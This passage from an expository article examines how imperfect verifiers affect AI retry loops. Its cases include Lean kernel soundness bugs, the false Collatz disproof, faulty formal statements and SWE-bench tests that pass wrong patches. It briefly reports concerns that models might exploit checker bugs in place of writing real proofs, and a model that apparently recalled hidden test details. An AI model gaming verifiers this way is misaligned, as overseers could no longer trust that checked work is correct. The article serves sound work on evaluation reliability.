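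They also use a simple model to explain why the best number of attempts is usually small. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. The odds that an accepted program is right are then 5.1 to 1 on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third, and they level off at about 0.6. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, two attempts are best. If it does ten times as much harm, Llama 3.1 8B is not worth using. If it does less than 0.6 times as much, there should be no limit on attempts, because even an attempt at a hard task does more good than harm on average.

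To apply such a rule, we need to know how success rates vary between questions and how often the verifier errs. Iyengar estimates both from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 answers per question, using questions whose correct answers are known. The estimates are useful only if the pilot's questions and generator resemble those the system will have in use. The user has to supply the value of c. A bug in a throwaway script may waste a few minutes, while one in a payment system could cost far more than the program was worth.

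### The first accepted answer or the highest-scored one

Setting a threshold turns a verifier that gives scores into one that accepts or rejects. A stricter threshold lowers f but also lowers τ, so precision improves only if f falls by the larger factor. Bae tested this on 173 MATH-500 problems that a small Llama model usually failed. With the most informative reward model, a threshold that accepted 5% of wrong answers accepted 54% of correct ones, and a threshold that accepted 1% of wrong answers accepted only 15% of correct ones. The multiplier τ/f therefore rose only from about 11 to 15, while the number of attempts needed rose several-fold.

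The alternative is to draw a fixed number of answers and return the one with the highest score. Iyengar proves that, as the number of answers grows, the chance of being right approaches the precision among answers with the very highest scores. This can be better or worse than the average precision above a threshold. Suppose the success rate is 0.2 and two verifiers give scores as follows:

| Score | Correct answers, either verifier | Wrong answers, verifier A | Wrong answers, verifier B |
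|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| Medium | 60% | 19% | 10% |
| Low | 20% | 80% | 80% |

If we take the first answer that scores at least medium, both verifiers have τ = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and precision is 50%. If we instead take the highest-scored answer, the chance of being right with verifier A rises as we draw more answers, to 59% with ten and 83% with a hundred. With verifier B, the chance peaks at 41% with seven answers and then falls toward 33%, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that B scores highly.

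In practice, picking the answer a verifier scores highest can work better or worse than relying on a judge's verdict to accept answers, depending on the task. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of several AI judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score out of 4 to 64 was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that AI judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict.

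Highest-score selection also never abstains. On SWE-bench Verified, it resolved more issues than the best fixed threshold, by 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 points with sixteen. But this comparison counted an abstention the same as a wrong fix. When a wrong answer is worse than no answer, we can return the highest-scored answer only if its score is high enough.

### Sharing attempts between questions

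False acceptances also reduce the benefit of choosing carefully which problem to try next. Bae's method, which used another model's past results to pick promising problems, nearly doubled the share solved in its best case, but that result assumed a perfect verifier. Bae then added verifier errors on four hard sets of problems, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem, and measured the gain over trying the unsolved problems in turn.

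| Verifier errors | Gain in share of problems solved, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 to 11.7 |
| Accepts 1% of wrong answers | 2.7 to 10.1 |
| Accepts 2% of wrong answers | 1.9 to 7.3 |
| Accepts 5% of wrong answers | 0 to 0.6 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers | 3.1 to 12.1 |

A problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer to it, right or wrong. If f is 5%, even an impossible problem leaves after 20 attempts on average, and the solvable ones leave sooner. A budget of 16 attempts per problem then clears nearly the whole pool in any order. Bae shows that trying the problems with the highest success rates first is still best, but there is little left to gain. On one of the four sets, half of the largest possible gain was lost once f times the average number of attempts reached about 0.25, which for 16 attempts means an f of only 1.6%.

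If we know nothing about the questions in advance, verifier errors don't change the best order for attempting them. Meir and colleagues prove that Reset-and-Discard, which gives each unsolved question one attempt per round, still finds the most correct answers per attempt as long as τ is greater than f. But their measure doesn't count the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Anyone harmed by those answers also needs a rule for when to stop.

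### Adding a stronger check

A verifier with a high f can still be useful as a filter before a more reliable one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that can accept an answer, reject it, or send it to a stronger and more expensive check, such as human review. It describes a trade-off between wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and the number of expensive checks.

Suppose only one attempt in a hundred is correct and a person can always recognize a correct answer. Without an automatic check, the person reviews 100 answers on average to find a correct one. A check with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05 has a precision of only 15% here. But if the person reviews only the answers it accepts, and the system retries after each rejection, the person needs only about 6.5 reviews per correct answer. Because the check rejects one correct answer in ten, the generator needs 111 attempts on average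 instead of 100.

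## Proof checkers: a nearly sound verifier and the problem of the statement

A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers is little use on questions a model rarely gets right. Formal proof checkers come much closer to accepting no wrong answers. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and a new proof can use any of them.

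An AI model can write a proof, submit it to Lean, and try again if Lean rejects it. This is the retry loop of the conversion theorem, with a verifier that hardly ever accepts a wrong answer. The proof can be millions of lines long, and nobody needs to understand it.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a *type*, which describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. De Moura, in *Lean*, defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. To prove that 3 is odd, we supply the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If we supply 2 instead, Lean rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

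People and AI models write long proofs using *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this expression", instead of spelling out every step. The tactics produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logical language. This proof serves as a certificate, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step of it against a fixed set of rules. Errors in a tactic therefore don't put the result at risk, because the kernel will reject a faulty proof.

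AI has made such proofs much quicker to produce. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This was *autoformalization*, in which an AI model translates a proof that people have already written.

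### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, before anyone had published a readable version. The hypothesis, a famous open problem, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood ones. Alpöge found the proof by working with the company's model Claude, as Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. He didn't release a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

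The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Their checks followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
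2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Several kernels by different programmers accepted the exported proof. The export is plain data, so code hidden in the original files could not interfere with this check.

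Some checkers failed to accept the proof at first, which took extra time to resolve but did not cast doubt on the result. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one kernel, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them once he raised the limit. The versions of two other kernels that came with Lean could not process one of the proof's definitions, but a newer version of one of these kernels accepted the whole proof.

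A written proof is much harder to certify. Torres notes that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that was also meant to prove the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Finding none would not have shown that the draft was correct.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of it, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language.

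De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types of data, including *nested* ones, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For some nested types, the kernel dropped part of the definition without checking it, so an invalid expression in that part went unnoticed. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short example and reported the bug, and the Lean developers had a fix within an hour.

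Nanoda did inspect the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let the invalid expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug a week before the report about Lean, so only an outdated version accepted the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Unlike another round of Freivalds' check, running the same kernel again doesn't reduce the risk of a false acceptance, because it returns the same result every time. A second kernel helps only if it rejects some of the false proofs that the first accepts. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a million, but this estimate is of little use when someone designs a proof to pass both.

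Lawrence Paulson, who develops the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent kernels are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either. He thinks the underlying problem is that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems build features such as recursive data types from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, so a mistake in building them can't produce a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

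Two days later, de Moura reported contrary evidence. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to search Lean's kernel for more bugs, and nanoda caught every one the system found. Independent kernels are therefore useful, although these bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from attempts to pass off false proofs as real. Paulson's point about size still stands, because the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature he would move out of the kernel.

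### Kernels with a proof of their own

A more thorough remedy is to prove that a kernel never accepts a false proof, as Alkassar and colleagues did for their matching checker. Lean began shipping with two such kernels, con-leche and con-ron, in October 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

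The proof of consistency interprets Lean in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type corresponds to a member of the set. A statement is a type and its proofs are objects of that type, so a proof of a statement corresponds to a member of the statement's set. The consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation. Since the set for a contradiction is empty, con-leche cannot accept a proof of one.

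This guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent and that the official kernel checked the consistency proof correctly. The compiler that turns con-leche into a runnable program could also have a bug. To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well, so a false proof is very unlikely to pass both checkers.

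In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI model try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to, although some people had worried that models would search for kernel bugs instead of writing the proofs they were asked for. Models have, however, become very good at finding such bugs.

### Hidden assumptions and skipped checks

Even with a perfect kernel, a file can appear to contain a complete proof when it doesn't. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for parts the author hasn't proved yet. It also lets authors declare *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author who declares the theorem as an axiom can "prove" it in one line.

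The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Gaps and errors in the theorem's own proof | A placeholder in an earlier result that the proof uses |
| A list of the axioms used | Placeholders and added axioms anywhere in the proof | A theorem that some code inserted without sending it to the kernel |
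| Rechecking the stored proofs with lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Deliberately corrupted files, or code that changes how Lean reads the statement |
| The comparator tool with several kernels | Altered statements, malicious code, and bugs in some of the kernels | A wrong statement in the trusted file, or a bug that affects every kernel |

The check marks aren't enough to show that a proof is valid. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a joke proof of a few lines with blue check marks beside it. The proof relies on *native evaluation*, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. When asked for a piece of text starting at an absurdly large position, the compiled code returns the whole text, while Lean's logical definition gives an empty one. Together, the two results imply that an empty text is the same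 as a nonempty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction. The kernel's deductions were correct, but they started from a false axiom. Listing the axioms the proof uses exposes the trick, since a valid proof normally uses only three standard ones.

The list of axioms can also be incomplete. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2023), Buzzard shows a proof of a contradiction for which Lean reported no axioms. An external checker would have caught it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a similar gap in older versions of Lean, where a tactic called `apply?` could appear to succeed even though the kernel had not accepted the theorem. At least three of the published proofs claimed for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

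Comparator, the strictest check in the manual, starts from a *challenge* file containing the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The user writes or inspects this file, and the AI model submits a solution separately. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated environment, exports the proof, and tests whether it proves exactly the statement in the challenge, using only permitted axioms. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends comparator for all of them.

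### When the formal statement is wrong

None of these checks can show whether the statement in the challenge file is the one the user meant. Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would at least be noticeable, because no proof could pass and the system would abstain. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, since the system then returns a valid proof of something the user didn't ask for. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention Problem 124 from the list of Paul Erdős's problems, whose formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of the weaker version.

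Checking a statement can be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a couple of lines because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

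Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right. If a mistake had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But a mistake that added an item to the list would leave the theorem true, and the proof would still pass.

Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumes it does will trust results that Lean hasn't checked.

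### Errors in benchmarks

Faulty statements also affect the benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, a little over 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a computer could confirm a fault for 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. These figures are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions, one problem can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. Half of the confirmed faults came from one benchmark, ProverBench, which contained 199 axioms.

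Many of the warnings involve Lean's arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a result, so dividing by zero gives 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 in the natural numbers. A formula that is correct on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. Other faults come from incomplete translation. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but its Lean version leaves out the equality cases.

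These faults can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with confirmed faults and tested two AI provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the faulty problems, which were impossible to prove, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

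Retrying until a statement compiles doesn't ensure that it matches the original. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges agreed that it matched the original. Their own agent, which could revise its work using Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled failed the test for faithfulness.

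Newer models make far fewer such mistakes. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 itself then reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected from the two models. Their review, which was validated against human labels, found only four real errors, so most of the rejections were wrong.

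### A correct theorem and a different written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a valid proof even though the written one is still wrong.

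They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to these equations can *blow up*, or become infinite, in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a long paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of one function to control the first m derivatives of another, while the closest Lean version needs m + 5. The two arguments sum different infinite series, and the Lean version needs the extra derivative because it uses a cruder bound. Another estimate, for the pressure in the fluid, is stated and proved differently in Lean.

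Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean code as a check of OpenAI's paper. They accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But Lean has checked only a weaker estimate than the one in the paper. This matters to someone who wants to use the sharper estimate in other work, though not to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up.

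They also prove that faithful translation of mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving ambiguities can be arbitrarily difficult. No program can therefore translate every text correctly. People can still compare one paper with its formal version line by line, as Bastounis and colleagues did for these estimates.

### The cost of checking

The conversion theorem also requires a check that takes little computation. Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than finding one, but AI models now write proofs so long that ordinary computers can't check them. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He couldn't confirm anything until the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

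Rechecking an exported proof can take much less time. The export for the Riemann hypothesis was about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland reports that nanoda checked it in 28 minutes using 80 parallel threads, and that con-leche took just over three minutes using 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. These requirements are modest for a single important theorem but would be heavy for every failed attempt in a retry loop. A model can usually avoid this by working on one lemma at a time and rechecking only the files that its changes affect.

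Proofs keep growing, though. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with over a billion. He writes that the current way of using external kernels won't work at that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on checkers that process only what has changed.

### How much trust remains

Hales and Buzzard address different doubts. Hales considers whether Lean's logic can be trusted. He cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a logic closely related to Lean's, and translates a version of that logic back into set theory with some added assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in that version of the logic would therefore imply one in the extended set theory. The failures described above came from programming mistakes, from proofs that relied on extra axioms or bypassed the kernel, and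 from faulty statements, not from Lean's logic.

Buzzard asks whether a particular collection of code proves what its authors say it does. He considers Lean code an important signal, but only after someone has run the tests, and for many of OpenAI's papers nobody had done so systematically by mid-November 2026. He had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail. So far, OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

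The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically "an appeal to authority" because he hasn't studied the proofs and convinced himself. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, so this authority is easier to test than a referee's opinion, but repeating them doesn't explain why the theorem is true. A reader can understand why 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 from two lines of arithmetic, while for the Riemann hypothesis there are 17 million lines of Lean and, as yet, no readable account of the argument.

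## Software tests: a partial check

Few programs come with a proof that Lean or a similar tool could check. Programmers usually rely on tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite of tests often runs in seconds or minutes, which is fast enough for a retry loop. But a test suite isn't a sound check, because passing shows only that the program is correct on the inputs tested.

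Suppose someone asks for a program that recognizes leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes all three tests, although it wrongly counts 1900 and 2100 as leap years.

Random tests are weaker than Freivalds' check, in which every round exposes a wrong matrix product with probability at least 1/2. A random test exposes a faulty program only as often as the program errs, which can be arbitrarily rare. The faulty leap-year program is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so a hundred random tests miss the error 47% of the time. Testing every input is rarely possible. For example, a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all would take almost 600 years at a billion tests per second.

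Programmers often judge a test suite by its *code coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run (unrelated to coverage in the sense of questions solved). Low code coverage shows that the tests leave a gap, but a suite can run every line and still have gaps. The leap-year program, for example, may be a single line, which any test runs in full. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that a test can run a line without checking the behavior that the line affects.

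### A missing conversion in Django

Many tests of AI-written code come from real projects. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of an issue and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a *patch*, a change to the code. The benchmark then runs hidden tests from the *pull request*, the change a developer proposed that originally resolved the issue. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the patch, while others check that existing features still work.

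*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how wrong patches can pass tests, using a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to change how Django passes on the password when it starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. The new method uses the Python function `subprocess.run` and an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. The function accepts only text as the value of an environment variable, so the developer's patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`.

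Twenty-five AI-written patches leave out this conversion. All 25 pass the original test because its password, "secret", is already text. With a numeric password such as 12345, the developer's version works but the 25 patches fail. The HumanEval task whose tests contained only whole numbers had a similar gap.

Yu and colleagues attribute such gaps to the tests' original purpose. Developers write the tests to confirm that one particular patch works, but the benchmark uses them to check whether any patch someone might write is correct.

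### How many passing patches are wrong

To measure how often this happens, Yu and colleagues took the top 30 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and collected their 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. They used GPT-5 to write additional tests for each task and reran the patches, and 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stronger tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

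Some of the new tests were also wrong. The team inspected them by hand, found 53 tasks with new tests that required details of the developer's own patch, and corrected these tests. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, 1,683 patches, or 15%, were still rejected. Of 100 rejected patches that the team examined closely, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

The 19.78% is the share of passing patches that are wrong. The false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong patches that pass, which we can estimate roughly. Thirty systems with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, so about 3,959 must have failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, the tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, and f is about 36%. Passing the tests then multiplies the odds that a patch is right by less than 3, compared with 18 for the example verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

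In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) estimate a lower error rate for three older systems, about 11% of passing patches, but they counted a patch as wrong only when they were certain. Some errors were easy to find. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, and 7.8% of the passing patches failed when Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests.

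### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests from a repository can also depend on choices that are not in the task description. Engineers had screened SWE-bench Verified for this problem before its release, but many cases remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%.

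One of the flawed tasks is to add type hints to the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that looks for errors in Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer happened to create and the description doesn't mention. A correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests have checked anything. Another task comes from a pull request that resolved three issues. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

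The 138 tasks were among the hardest for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of SWE-bench Verified would be affected. On a flawed task, the true acceptance rate τ may be close to zero, and retrying succeeds only when a patch happens to match the developer's choices. A model can also match them from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. On one task, the model's written reasoning included both a parameter that the tests needed and the version of Django that had introduced it.

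OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, but withdrew this advice in July 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

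*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. In 141 of these 480 tasks, the tests required something that the description didn't state. Another 247 had faults in the scripts or computing environment that ran the tests. For example, one environment lacked a program that a test needed, so the test never ran, and the script counted this as a failure. After engineers reviewed a flagged task and corrected its description, another engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the developer's patch had to solve it from the new description alone. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

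Some of those passes may still be wrong, because the repairs mostly dealt with false rejections. In a task from a project called flipt, the tests for a new cache covered only its error cases, so a cache that stored nothing would pass. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests instead of writing better ones, and they probably missed others. Yu and colleagues had earlier strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one system had passed. On 97 of those tasks, the new tests rejected a patch that the old ones had accepted. Running wrong patches against a test suite seems to reveal more gaps than reading the tests does.

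### Why contest tests do better

Tests for programming contests let fewer wrong programs through. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had AI models repair programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The official judge of the contest website LeetCode rejected only four (1.85%) of 216 repaired programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems.

That figure is low partly because the programs were nearly correct before the models changed them. For programs that models write from scratch, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites 6.5%, from a sample of 101. Like the 19.78% for SWE-bench Verified, both figures are shares of passing programs, so they also depend on how often the models are right.

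Contest problems are well suited to testing. The problem statement defines which outputs are correct for every permitted input, so the tests don't need to rely on unstated choices. Test writers also expect wrong programs and try to make them fail. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a typical mix of every possible small input, large random inputs, and inputs that break tempting but faulty shortcuts.

Contests also leave behind many human submissions with known verdicts, which researchers can use to measure a test suite's error rates. *CodeContests+* (2025) uses 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem to estimate how often its tests accept each kind. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025) accept every correct program and reject every wrong one in its collection, although a new program could still contain an error that none of the collected programs has. A repository issue, by contrast, usually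 comes with one accepted patch and no collection of wrong ones.

The advantage depends on good tests, which some datasets of contest problems lack. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that one dataset's tests contradicted the known verdicts on about 6,000 submissions. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests per problem increased.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

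A patch can resolve an issue and still be unsuitable for the project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Of the 296, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests.

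Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, or accepted into their code. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. After adjusting for this baseline, METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. On average, the models' adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

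The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others only because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the study doesn't show that half of the passing patches are wrong. The models also had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as human developers usually do, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study mainly illustrates the fifth premise of the conversion theorem, that the specification describes what the user wants. Maintainers want code they can read and maintain, and the tests don't check for this.

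METR also looked for false rejections by showing the maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. False rejections may therefore be much less common outside the hard tasks that OpenAI examined, although this is a small sample.

### Ways to strengthen tests

In *mutation testing*, programmers introduce small errors into a correct program and see whether the tests catch them. If we delete the rule about centuries from a correct leap-year program, we get the faulty one described above. It passes the tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, so the suite needs another year, such as 1900. But some changes have no effect, so no test can detect them. For example, replacing 400 with 16 in the leap-year program doesn't change its results, because a year divisible by 100 is divisible by 400 exactly when it is divisible by 16. No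 general method can recognize every harmless change.

Yu and colleagues used an AI model to write plausible but wrong patches and then to write tests that reject them. This exposed wrong patches on many more additional tasks than increasing code coverage did. Their initial AI-written tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Tests for lines that the initial tests had missed raised this number to 198, and tests against the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

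*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to write tests that would produce different results for a passing patch and the developer's patch. They found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy rejected ordinary coordinates for a point because a check for imaginary numbers malfunctioned in a certain mode. The developer fixed the check, but the AI-written patch switched it off in that mode, so the library also accepted imaginary coordinates, which it should have rejected.

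A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, because the issue may allow both behaviors. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that differed and were certain that 28.6% were wrong. Differential testing also needs a second program we already trust. Benchmarks have the developer's patch, and someone speeding up an old program has the old version, but for a new feature there is usually nothing to compare with.

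Testers can also write *adversarial tests* aimed at one particular program. Participants in some contests "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input on which it fails. Shi and colleagues automated this with an AI agent that reads a program, tries small inputs and then writes inputs intended to break it, such as one so large that a slow program exceeds the time limit. A separate program checks that each input obeys the rules of the problem, and a known correct solution supplies the expected output. Adversarial tests can find errors that a fixed suite misses, but each candidate program requires a new search.

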